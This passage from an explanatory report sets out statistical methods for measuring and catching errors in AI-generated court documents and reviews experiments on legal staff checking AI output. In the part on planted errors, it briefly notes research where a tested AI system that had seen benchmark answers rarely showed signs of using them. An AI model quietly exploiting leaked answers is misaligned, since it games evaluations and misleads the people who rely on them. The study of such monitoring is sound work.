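A random sample is more useful for measuring errors than for removing them, if it is large enough. The chance that a clerk catches an error in one sampled document is *pc*, or 1.2 percent in the example, so the chance of catching none in *n* documents is (1 − *pc*)ⁿ. A clerk who checks 50 documents a month therefore has about a 55 percent chance of reporting no errors that month, even though the system produces 200 faulty documents a month. If the clerk checks 500 documents, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

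Under the rule of three, a reviewer who finds no errors in a sample of *n* items can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article explaining the rule to surgeons, credits it to the Canadian statistician Hanley. The limit is the error rate that would produce an error-free sample only 5 percent of the time. If the rate is *x*, the chance of an error-free sample is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when *x* is close to 3/*n*.

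The rule holds only if clerks catch every error in the documents they check. They miss some, so 3/*n* is a limit on *pc*, the rate of errors that clerks catch. The court has to divide by *c* to get a limit on the error rate itself. A clean sample of 500 gives an upper limit of 1 percent, not 0.6 percent. A clean sample of 50 gives a limit of 10 percent, which could mean as many as 1,000 faulty documents a month.

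Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, make the same adjustment for missed flaws in records of AI test runs. To conclude that fewer than 5 percent of records are flawed, a reader who catches every flaw must read about 60 records and find no flaws. The number rises to about 75 for a reader who catches 80 percent of flaws and about 120 for one who catches half.

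In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object that the rule of three ignores everything known before the sample. They argue that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and recommend combining the sample with earlier evidence. If the invented office had found about six errors in every sample of 500 for the past year, a clean sample of 50 this month should hardly change its estimate. The error rate is probably neither zero nor 10 percent. A court that has just installed its software has no such history, so the rule of three is a sensible starting point.

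Even a sample that turns up errors gives only a rough estimate. If the clerks catch 6 errors in 500 documents, or 1.2 percent, the office can divide that by the catch rate to estimate an error rate of 2 percent. But because of chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or between 70 and 430 faulty documents a month. To halve that range, the office would have to read roughly four times as many documents.

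The precision of a spot-check depends on the number of documents in the sample and hardly at all on how many the court handles. A random 500 from Palm Beach County's 50,000 automated documents a month would be nearly as informative about that county as 500 from 10,000 are about the invented office. A policy that fixes a percentage, such as "check 5 percent", therefore makes a large court read more than it needs to and a small court too little. Vendors may supply margins of error, but court staff still have to interpret them. Butler, in *When tools aren't enough*, an article on AI in legal discovery for the Thomson Reuters Institute, warns that many lawyers have no training in margins of error and leave the interpretation to vendors as well.

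The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, has spot-checked human work on a large scale. *Quality review of mass adjudication* describes how, for nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5 to 10 percent of judges' draft opinions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. The Board reported that 94 percent of its decisions were accurate. The researchers concluded that this figure was wrong, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). One of them, David Ames, called it "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". Ames had been chief of quality review at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute that published the study. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found shortfalls in how the Board calculated its accuracy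 rate. The Board based the rate on checking drafts for certain types of error, which it had defined itself.

The Board's sample was random and far larger than most courts could manage, but readers can't measure errors they overlook or don't count, whatever the sample. If the Board's attorneys had caught 60 percent of errors, for example, a measured accuracy of 94 percent would have meant a true accuracy of 90 percent.

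### How long a worse model goes unnoticed

An error rate can jump when a vendor updates the model behind a tool. Williams notes that a model's performance can change even when its name and version stay the same, so the court may not hear about the update. Suppose the invented office's error rate rises overnight from 2 to 6 percent. The office now produces 600 faulty documents a month instead of 200.

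If the office spreads its 500 spot-checks evenly over four weeks, clerks read 125 documents a week. They caught an average of 1.5 errors a week before the error rate jumped, and now catch 4.5. The supervisor needs a rule for when to investigate, because even a week at the old rate will sometimes bring three or four errors by chance. If the supervisor investigates at five, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. After the jump, each week has a 47 percent chance of reaching five, so the supervisor needs about two weeks on average to notice. In that time the software produces about 200 more faulty documents than it would have at the old rate. The supervisor also has an 8 percent chance of going four weeks with no alarm.

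The jump takes much longer to notice with a smaller sample. If the clerks read only 50 documents a month and the supervisor investigates whenever they catch two or more errors, noticing it takes almost two months on average. More than 700 extra faulty documents go through, and the supervisor gets slightly more false alarms.

Under full review, the number of errors clerks catch would rise from about 6 to about 18 a day. A supervisor would see the change on the first day, but only if somebody counts the corrections. Clerks who each fix a few more entries than usual may not realize that their colleagues are doing the same.

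Factories have long dealt with this problem by changing how much they inspect. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector starts by checking every item. After a set number of good items in a row, the inspector checks only a fraction of those that follow, and goes back to checking every item as soon as one is defective.

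The invented office could require 100 clean documents in a row before it drops to a 5 percent sample. At the usual error rate, its clerks would read about 15 percent of all documents over time. If the error rate tripled, they would keep finding errors and returning to full checks, and would read about 67 percent. The office would not need to know in advance when the model would change, but it would need clerks who can drop other work at short notice, since the reading load could more than quadruple within days.

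### Choosing which documents to read

Most of the arithmetic above depends on random sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection. A clerk who opens the first 25 documents each morning isn't taking a random sample, because overnight filings may differ from afternoon ones.

An inspector can test a random sample to decide whether to accept or reject a whole batch. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the US military used this method on bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have destroyed them all, while testing none risked failures in battle. NIST calls the method "the middle of the road" between no inspection and 100 percent inspection, and stresses that its main purpose is to decide whether to accept the batch, not to estimate its quality.

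A court using acceptance sampling could hold each night's 500 entries, have clerks check 50 at random in the morning, and release the rest only if they find no errors. If one night's entries have a 20 percent error rate because the software mishandles a new form, the check will almost certainly expose the problem. The method does little for a steady 2 percent error rate. Clerks would then catch an error in about 45 percent of the batches and read those in full, although those batches would be no worse than the others. They would read about half of all documents and leave about 139 faulty ones, roughly as many as if they read a random half. Acceptance sampling therefore suits a court whose software usually makes few errors but occasionally produces a batch with many.

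ASTM, which publishes technical standards, defines average quality after sampling inspection by assuming that inspectors find and replace every defective item in a rejected lot. Clerks who catch 60 percent of errors would not meet that assumption, so a court that used a factory's sampling tables would underestimate how many errors remain.

A stratified sample divides the documents into groups and samples each one. Suppose 1,000 of the invented office's documents are handwritten and 150 of those are faulty, while only 50 of the 9,000 typed documents are faulty. A simple random sample of 500 would include about 50 handwritten documents, too few to estimate their error rate precisely. The office could instead read 250 of each kind and learn more about the handwritten documents, where the software makes more errors. It would then have to weight the results, because handwritten documents would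 make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. Even if the reader made no mistakes, the unweighted sample would give an error rate of about 8 percent when the true rate is 2 percent.

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, studied 46,479 translations by three AI models of passages in Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Metzger ranked the translations with a preliminary risk score, divided them into six groups and took 500 from each. In the group that the score rated riskiest, 28 percent had a major error, compared with 1.4 to 4.6 percent in the others. The share was 6.9 percent in the whole sample, but an estimated 2.9 percent across all the translations once Metzger weighted each group by its actual size. Three other AI models labeled the errors with the help of a human translation, so these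 figures depend on those models' judgment.

Under risk-based review, staff read the documents most likely to be wrong. The residual error rate becomes *p*(1 − *rc*), where *r* is the share of faulty documents that fall in the group staff read. If the invented office read all 1,000 handwritten documents and no others, *r* would be 75 percent. Clerks would correct 90 faulty documents in 67 hours and leave 110 uncorrected. Full review would leave 80 but take ten times as long.

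Real risk scores separate good output from bad less accurately. Metzger estimates that the 20 percent of translations rated riskiest by the preliminary score contained 40 percent of the major errors. At that rate, the invented office would read 2,000 documents, correct 48 errors and leave 152, compared with 176 left after a random sample of the same size. With a refined score, the riskiest 20 percent contained about 61 percent of the major errors, or 55 percent on translations that Metzger had not used to tune the score.

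Metzger got much better results by having strong AI models grade each translation. The 10 percent with the worst grades contained 82 percent of the major errors in the sample of 3,000. This figure probably overstates how well the method works, since the three models that gave the grades also decided what counted as a major error. The grades were still the best of the signals when Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labeled 500 translations by hand.

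Other tests of AI as a screening tool are less encouraging. Mohl and colleagues had two models scan records of AI test runs for four kinds of flaw. A single model found between 17 and 93 percent of the flaws that people confirmed, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

A court that reads only the risky documents, such as the filings that Charlotte County's software flags, doesn't know what errors remain in the rest. To address this, Mohl and colleagues had people read both records that the scanners had flagged and records that they hadn't, then weighted the results. A clerk's office could do the same by adding a small random sample of unflagged filings to its review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges (2026)* proposes a related design in which an AI model rates every output and human experts rate a carefully chosen subsample. The number of human reviews needed depends on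 how well the AI's ratings predict the experts'.

### Measuring the catch rate

Every estimate so far needs a value for *c*, the catch rate, which a court can't get from its correction log. One way to measure it is to plant errors. A supervisor copies 50 documents whose data is correct, changes one entry in each copy, mixes the copies with ordinary work and counts how many of the errors the clerks correct. If they correct 30, the estimated catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. With 200 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about seven percentage points either way. The supervisor should keep the copies separate from the live record so that a missed planted error can't end up on a real hearing notice.

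Planting errors saves a great deal of searching. Mohl and colleagues suggest using about 100 confirmed flaws to get a usable estimate of how many flaws a reviewer finds. At the invented office's error rate, someone would have to check 5,000 documents very carefully to find 100 real errors.

Planted errors are a good test of review only if they resemble real ones. Mohl and colleagues added artificial flaws to their material because real ones were rare. In some cases, they told the AI system being tested to reveal that it had seen the answer, and the scanners almost always flagged those cases. When the system had the answer but wasn't told to reveal this, it rarely showed clear signs of using it. A court that plants only misspelled names and impossible dates would similarly overestimate how well its clerks catch plausible but wrong dates.

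*Do large language models scrutinise what they review? (2026)* tests AI models as reviewers of scientific manuscripts by planting different types of error. Some change a number in the abstract to contradict the results, others overstate a claim, and others reverse a conclusion. A similar test for courts could change a sum of money in a summary, strengthen "alleged" to "admitted", or reverse who owes whom. Sorting errors by type matters because reviewers catch some types better than others. Williams describes a test in which AI tools looked for planted errors in legal briefs. The tools reliably found nonexistent cases, but not wrong page references or misdescribed content.

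Two independent reviewers can provide an estimate of missed errors without planted errors. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, worked out the method for misprints in a book. Suppose two clerks separately read the same batch. Ana finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 18 of those are the same. Ana found 18 of the 24 errors Ben found, so her catch rate is about 75 percent. Ben found 18 of Ana's 30, so his is about 60 percent. If Ana's 30 errors are 75 percent of the total, the batch contains about 40. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap: 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together the clerks found 36 different errors, so about 4 remain that neither noticed.

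Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. It becomes unreliable when the overlap is small. If the clerks had found 5 and 4 errors with 1 in common, the formula would give a total of 20, but with 2 in common it would give 10. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend an adjustment by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. This lowers the estimate of 20 to 14 and leaves the estimate of 40 almost unchanged. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) has since given Polya's estimate a more detailed mathematical basis.

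Polya's method assumes that the clerks' chances of noticing an error are independent. If Ben can see Ana's corrections, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The same happens if some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Suppose a batch contains 30 easy errors, which each clerk catches 90 percent of the time, and 30 hard ones, which each catches 10 percent of the time. Each clerk will find about 30 errors, and about 25 will be found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 37 when there are actually 60.

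Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people and found that Chapman's version led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from real inspections, found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates were substantially too low. Both findings can hold because an estimate can be too low and still be high enough to justify another inspection. For a court with two reviewers, the 40 errors in the example are probably a minimum.

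Errors that are hard to notice also make a second full review less useful. If every error in the invented office were equally easy to catch, a second review would reduce the 80 remaining faulty documents to 32. But suppose clerks catch half of the 200 errors 90 percent of the time and the other half only 30 percent of the time. The average catch rate is still 60 percent and the first review still leaves 80 errors, but 70 of them are the hard kind, so the second review leaves about 50. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, calculated several cases of this kind. After two readings, the number of remaining errors was 1.2 to 2.1 times what a constant catch rate would predict, and after four readings it was up to 22 times the prediction. He proposed grouping errors by how hard they are to notice and tracking each group separately, which a court could do with errors it plants.

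### Why omissions survive repeated reading

Omissions can be impossible to notice for someone who reads only the output. Williams writes, "Nothing in the output points to what is absent". Suppose the invented office's software also writes summaries, and that of its 200 faulty documents, 150 contain something false and 50 leave something out. Clerks who read only the output catch 80 percent of the documents with false statements and none of those with omissions. They correct 120 documents, so their overall catch rate is still 60 percent. Of the 80 faulty documents left, 30 contain false statements and 50 have omissions. A second reading of the same kind would reduce the 30 to 6 but leave all 50 documents with omissions uncorrected.

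The measurements would also miss the omissions. Two clerks who read only the summaries would not find any, so the overlap formula would count none. Planted errors would reveal the problem only if the supervisor also deleted material from summaries, such as a counterclaim, because a clerk would have to open the filing to notice the deletion.

Going back to the source is harder for some tasks than for others. For extracted data, the source is a page, and some omissions show up as blanks in a form's required fields. For a transcript, the source is the recording, and for a summary, it is the whole document. Legal research has no such limited source, because a missing case could be anywhere in the law. Williams reports that a New York judge has identified disregard of controlling appellate authority as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

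A spot-check gives a court time to examine each document slowly, because it covers only a few hundred. Worledge and colleagues report that the research assistants who applied detailed guidelines to the Los Angeles files took 14.1 minutes a case, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys took. At that pace, the invented office could compare 500 documents with their sources in about 118 hours, while comparing all 10,000 would take 2,350. Checking the sample would leave most omissions in place, but the office could estimate how common they are.

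### Whether a sample says anything about a single document

Williams argues that statistics don't apply to generated documents because each one is unique, so a judgment about one doesn't carry over to the next. If that is right, much of this arithmetic is useless for them. Williams adds that checking generated text can take as much work as writing it, that unique documents have no stable right answer to test against, and that a rate is not always the right standard. One invented case in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5 percent of the relevant documents in a lawsuit.

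Courts can measure error rates even when every document is unique, just as medical researchers measure how often a drug fails even though every patient is unique. If a court uses the same tool and instructions to summarize 300 motions a month, the summaries are similar enough that a random sample can show how often they leave out a requested remedy. Two good summaries may use different words, but readers can check both against a list of what any summary must contain. Readers can also agree well on legal questions if the instructions are clear. In the Los Angeles study, pairs of research assistants who reviewed the same case gave the same answer 88 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the legal requirement.

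The objection is a good reason to define the stream narrowly. A court can learn little about errors in 500-page scanned records from the error rate for typed two-page motions, and a rate measured before a model update may not hold afterward. A judge who asks a chatbot one unusual question has no stream to sample from. The time needed for checking is also a real obstacle, although checking 50 summaries takes much less time than checking all 300.

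Williams is right that a sample can't show that an individual document is correct. If the hypothetical office finds no errors in a sample of 500 documents, each unread document may still have up to a 1 percent chance of containing an error. A low overall error rate doesn't help a tenant whose hearing notice has the wrong date.

But full review doesn't guarantee that an individual document is correct either. After a clerk has read a document and passed it, the chance that it is still faulty is *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*). In the example, that is about 0.8 percent, down from 2 percent before the review, so the review removes more than half of the risk to that litigant. How much risk it removes in practice depends on the catch rate, which a court can learn only by testing its reviewers.

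## Experiments on default judgments, benefits claims and legal complaints

Researchers have begun to test how people work with AI on legal tasks, mostly with law students as participants. In the experiment closest to a court's daily work, Worledge and colleagues at Stanford built an AI assistant for the Los Angeles Superior Court's review of default judgments in debt cases. They also audited judgments the court had already granted, which shows how many errors human reviewers missed without AI.

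### How many faulty judgments the Los Angeles court granted

The cases come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue the debtors. Only 6 percent of defendants in the court's debt cases respond, so usually nobody points out a defect in the company's papers. California law requires the company to document the debt even when the defendant doesn't respond, and the court's attorneys check more than a dozen requirements in four minutes per case. They handle as many as 30,000 requests a year.

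Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three law students working as research assistants assessed each case independently, and their majority view counted as the correct answer. In 4 percent of the cases, or about eight, the court should have refused judgment, for instance because the company had sued too late. In 10 percent, it should have reduced the amount because the company asked for more than it had claimed in its complaint. In 32 percent, the company should have corrected lesser errors before the court granted judgment, such as an address with no evidence behind it.

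The researchers estimate that the court may issue more than a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year. This estimate is rough because the sample included only about eight serious cases. The true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, or 600 to 2,400 of 30,000 judgments.

An audit of granted judgments measures the errors that remain after review. It can't show what share of defects the attorneys catch, because the sample excludes requests they turned down. However, the researchers drew 92 of the cases from requests for judgment, whatever the outcome. The court granted all 92, including six with defects that should have stopped them. A court that normally caught 40 percent of such defects would still miss all six about one time in twenty. Attorneys may also have made some companies fix their papers before judgment, and the audit would count those cases as sound. Even so, the result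 suggests that four-minute reviews let many serious defects through.

The audit's own answers are also imperfect. Pairs of research assistants agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a filing met the requirement for the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. But most filings met this requirement, so two people who nearly always answered "satisfied" would often agree by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.50. Some of the "errors" that the court or the students in the later trial made may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

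### How the assistant finds and cites evidence

The software first converts the filings, many of them scanned images, into text and stores each page separately. For each legal question, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, it retrieves the four or ten pages closest in meaning. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then picks out the quotations and tables on those pages that are relevant to the answer.

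An ordinary text search looks for each quotation in the original filing. The software discards any quotation it can't find and replaces each one it finds with words copied directly from the filing. After this check, GPT-4.1 writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and numbered citations. A reviewer can click on a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page.

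This order of steps prevents the model from supporting its answer with an invented quotation. It also makes many answers quick to check. If the assistant reports that the last payment was on December 4, 2022, the reviewer can confirm the date by reading one line. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of an AI system's reasoning made people accept more wrong answers, while evidence they could check themselves reduced the problem.

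The assistant can quote a document accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the complaint gives one payment date and an account statement gives an earlier one, which would mean the claim was filed too late. If the search doesn't retrieve the statement, the assistant will cite the complaint, and a reviewer who reads only the cited line will find that the quotation matches. The researchers found that such failures were rare in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool. A "Not Satisfied" result takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to search the file for evidence the assistant may have overlooked.

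### What changed when students used the assistant

The researchers recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes, using a course they had designed with one of the court's attorneys. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases against a checklist of seven requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The main comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group.

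Average accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 percent. Time per requirement fell by 25.9 percent, or about 13 seconds, which cut the total for all seven requirements from nearly six minutes a case to a little over four.

The accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake. A student who accepts a defective filing harms the debtor, while one who rejects a valid filing delays the company and creates extra work for the court. Worledge and colleagues measure these mistakes with recall, the share of defective filings that students rejected, and precision, the share of rejections that were correct. Their rates imply the following counts.

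| Requirement | Defective filings | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Valid filings rejected without AI | Valid filings rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title (who has owned the debt) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
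| Agreement to the debt | 0 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | – | – | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Students with the assistant made 91 mistakes in 1,428 decisions, compared with 167 for those without it. Of the 76 mistakes they avoided, 68 were rejections of valid filings, so the gain in accuracy mostly benefited debt buyers whose papers were in order. The assistant helped students avoid concluding that evidence was missing when it was on a page they hadn't found.

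The gain for debtors was smaller and less certain. Students caught 75 percent of the defects alone and 84 percent with the assistant, a difference of eight defects that could be due to chance. Six of the eight concerned one requirement, that the company must not request more money than it claimed in its complaint. The article's text describes the change on this requirement as one or two cases, but its tables imply six.

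Recall fell slightly for the debtor's address, from 68 to 63 percent. The drop amounts to one filing out of 19, which is not evidence that the assistant made students worse at finding bad addresses. Both groups missed about a third of the bad addresses, which matters more than the small difference between them. Both groups also caught only three of six defects in the chain of title. A break in that chain means the company hasn't proved that it owns the debt. Following the chain takes several steps of reasoning across documents, and a cited quotation does little to shorten that work.

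These figures are unstable. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, that recall on the charge-off balance fell from 82 to 76 percent with the assistant. In the current version, which covers slightly fewer reviews, it rises from 79 to 86 percent. When a requirement has only 14 or 17 defects, a couple of cases can reverse the result.

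### When the assistant was wrong

All the defects in the table are the debt buyers' errors. Assessing how well people review AI output also requires knowing what students did when the assistant gave a wrong answer.

According to Worledge and colleagues, students assisted by AI caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some on points that unassisted students got right. This over-reliance appeared across requirements but affected only a few cases for each. The researchers measured it by comparing separate groups of assisted and unassisted students on the same cases. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the assisted students would have done alone, but it can't show that any particular student was misled.

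Based on the published accuracy figures, the assistant working alone would have made about 106 mistakes in the same 1,428 decisions, and the students using it made 91. The students corrected most of the assistant's 106 mistakes, which means at least 54. To end up with 91, they must also have rejected its correct advice at least 39 times. Their review therefore removed about 15 more mistakes than it added.

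A court could not easily tell from its correction log alone which corrections were right. The arithmetic in the previous section assumed that reviewers never make a correct output wrong. That is probably close to true for a clerk comparing a case number with a page, but students applying legal requirements to 55 pages of debt records did make some correct outputs wrong.

The assistant alone was 93 percent accurate on whether the request matched the complaint, compared with 91 percent for students who used it and 90 percent for students who did not. The gap between the assistant alone and the assisted students amounts to about five decisions and may be chance. The assistant helped students catch more additional defects on this requirement than on any other. Assisted students caught six more defects than unassisted students but also rejected five more valid filings, so their overall accuracy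 hardly changed.

On the other six requirements, the assisted students did slightly better than the assistant alone. The researchers suggest that people and software make different mistakes and can correct each other, but the advantage over the assistant was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that the assistant helps a human reviewer and much weaker evidence that the human reviewer improves on the assistant.

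### How far the Los Angeles result applies to court staff

The participants were new to the work, while the court's staff often have months of experience with hundreds of cases. Experienced attorneys might spot a wrong recommendation faster. They might also come to trust the assistant after seeing it be right most of the time for a few weeks, an effect that couldn't be observed in a four-hour session.

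The students also worked in much better conditions than the court, with more time and a written checklist for every case, which the court doesn't use as standard. Without any AI, they caught eight of the 11 defects that should have barred judgment, while the court had caught none of six. If those conditions explain most of the difference, the court could catch more defects by adopting a checklist, whatever it decides about AI. But the students were also more willing to reject filings, which in itself catches more bad ones. They turned down 18 percent of the cases that had no such defect. With the assistant, students caught nine of the 11 defects and wrongly turned down 9 percent of the cases without one.

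The time limit also affected the results, because the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied when a student ran out of time. This counted as a miss if the filing was defective and as a correct answer if it was valid. Unassisted students were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would make the assistant look better at helping people catch defects and worse at preventing false alarms. Students averaged under six minutes a case, so the effect is unlikely to be large.

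GPT-4.1 is much less capable than the models available in late 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the trial can't show whether reviewers would catch a larger or smaller share of the rest. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could test the assistant with staff working under real time pressure.

### Editing AI drafts in Colorado

The Los Angeles reviewers answered yes-or-no questions, but much court work consists of editing drafts. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on editing at Colorado's labor department. The researchers worked with adjudicators, who decide whether people qualify for unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers trained a small open model,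 a version of Meta's LLaMA 3, to suggest topics and draft the questions.

Eight adjudicators each worked with the AI tool one week and without it the next, on past claims in which the worker had quit. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without, for 788 drafts in total. Six quality reviewers and senior managers from the department then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the better one, without knowing who or what had written them.

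Adjudicators kept the AI's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and threw it out almost entirely 1 percent of the time. In most other cases they edited it, and the quality reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the raw ones. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, since the adjudicators were doing more than approving the AI's drafts.

The evidence shows that the adjudicators took an active part, but not that they caught errors, because nobody recorded which drafts contained any. Suppose a worker mentions in passing that she quit over unsafe staffing, and the AI drafts four questions about her schedule and none about safety. An adjudicator who rewrites all four in plainer language has edited heavily and improved the draft, but still missed the question that could decide the claim. Another adjudicator who leaves a good draft unchanged has reviewed it correctly.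 The researchers measured editing by how many three-unit sequences of text the draft and the edited version shared, which shows how much the text changed but not whether the changes fixed anything.

The quality reviewers' preferences also don't show how many faults people caught when editing the AI drafts. The reviewers chose the draft they would rather send to a real person. This was a sensible test of overall quality, but it deliberately set no criteria, so a draft could win because it was shorter or more polite. To measure a catch rate, the researchers would have needed to list the faults in each AI draft first, then count how many remained after editing.

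The edited AI drafts were no better than questions that adjudicators wrote alone. They also took about as long, with an average saving of four seconds that could easily be due to chance. The tool helped with simple claims, but on complex ones adjudicators spent as much time correcting the draft as it saved them. In a court, careful editing may likewise only bring an AI draft up to the standard staff would have reached anyway, without saving time.

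Although the tool had no measurable benefit, all eight adjudicators called it useful and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved time. User feedback of this kind, which New York's courts also collected in their chatbot pilot, would not have revealed the lack of measurable benefit.

Comparing the AI's drafts with past work would also have been misleading. In 54 percent of comparisons, the quality reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions the department had actually sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the department's questions. But they also preferred the questions the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the department's past questions, by 56 to 26 percent. The participants may have been unusually skilled, had less time pressure than usual, or taken more care because researchers were watching. Any of these would also make reviewers catch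 more errors than they normally do, so a court should try to test its own reviewers during ordinary work.

The tool may have helped some people notice what they would otherwise have left out. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they might have missed, and they asked roughly one more question per claim when using it. The quality reviewers strongly preferred these adjudicators' AI-assisted drafts. Without the tool, the two had written weaker questions than their colleagues, but with it the gap disappeared. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

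### Summaries and highlighting in legal complaints

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of presenting AI output to people reading a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. In early 2022 they recruited 206 students from nine American law schools to read three complaints and answer detailed questions about them. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting in the text, some saw both, and the rest saw neither.

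Students with highlighting alone finished in about 16 minutes on average, 30 percent less time than the 22 minutes taken by those with no AI. The summary saved no time, and students who had both the summary and highlighting were slower than those with only highlighting. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in every group, with no meaningful difference.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people catch bad AI output, because the researchers removed it beforehand. From 100 complaints, they kept only those whose AI summary two experienced attorneys had both judged ready to publish, so the students had no faulty summaries to notice. The summaries were also far shorter than most that a judge would use. A one-sentence summary stating that a company tried to collect a debt with misleading information couldn't help a student find the company's address.

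The selection process is more informative about review than the trial itself. Two attorneys applied the same standard to 100 one-sentence summaries. Both approved 58, and at least one approved 91, so they disagreed about 33. A court that relies on one reviewer's approval of a longer summary should expect the result to depend at least partly on who reviews it.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe a small 2021 study by Norkute and others, in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced each summary cut the checking time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint and increased the reviewers' trust in the summaries. The study didn't measure how many faulty summaries the reviewers let through, so it can't show whether the faster checks were as good.

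This kind of highlighting could make omissions harder to notice, since it draws attention to the material the AI used. If the summary omits a second legal claim on page 12, that page may have little highlighting. However, in a parallel study with the same students, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting didn't change how readers divided their time among the parts of a complaint. This is somewhat reassuring, but the students were answering questions and had no reason to look for gaps in a summary.

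### Checking AI work against sources in Minnesota

In April 2026, University of Minnesota Law School professors Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published a trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 upper-level law students had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo stating the rule the sources established. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* says the topic was restrictions that stay attached to personal property when its owner changes, which few students would have known. Half the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this task, and half worked without AI.

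The students with AI had instructions much like those courts give their staff. Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the students were to upload the sources, ask the AI to state the rule, read the sources themselves, check the AI's answer against them and ask follow-up questions. Their memos were 50 to 70 percent better than the other group's, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and they finished sooner.

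The professors had expected the students who used AI to understand the law less well afterwards. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas & Co reports that the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers on a closed-book test of six questions. The AI group then did better at applying the rule to new facts, when neither group could use AI. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first memo, so it seems to have come from starting with a better statement of the rule.

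This matters for review because a person needs to understand the subject to recognize a wrong answer. A law clerk who drafts with AI and reads the sources may still be able to answer the judge's questions about them. The result is less useful as evidence that checking works, because the better memos could reflect either careful checking or an AI that made few mistakes when given five short sources.

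In the last task, every student had 20 minutes to improve their second memo with Gemini's help. Weaker memos tended to get better, and stronger ones tended to get worse. Schwarcz speculates that students who were tired and short of time deferred too much to the AI, which made their wording less precise. If he is right, they missed the loss of precision even though they had written the text themselves within the previous hour or so. A judge who asks AI to polish a finished order could lose a carefully chosen qualification in the same way.

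Regression to the mean could also explain some or all of this pattern. Any memo's score depends partly on luck, such as a generous grader or a guess that turned out well, so the highest-scoring memos will tend to score lower the second time and the lowest-scoring ones higher, even if the students' skill hasn't changed. Everyone used AI for the revision, so there was no group revising without it to show how large this effect was.

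The professors advise lawyers against using AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines. This advice seems sensible on either explanation, but it would be hard to follow in a clerk's office with a backlog, where time pressure is often the reason for using AI.

### The missing test with known errors

None of these experiments gave judges, clerks or practicing lawyers AI text with known errors and counted how many they caught. No published study appears to have done so. Williams reviewed research on legal AI in July 2026 and found no study that measured how easy the tools' failures are to detect.

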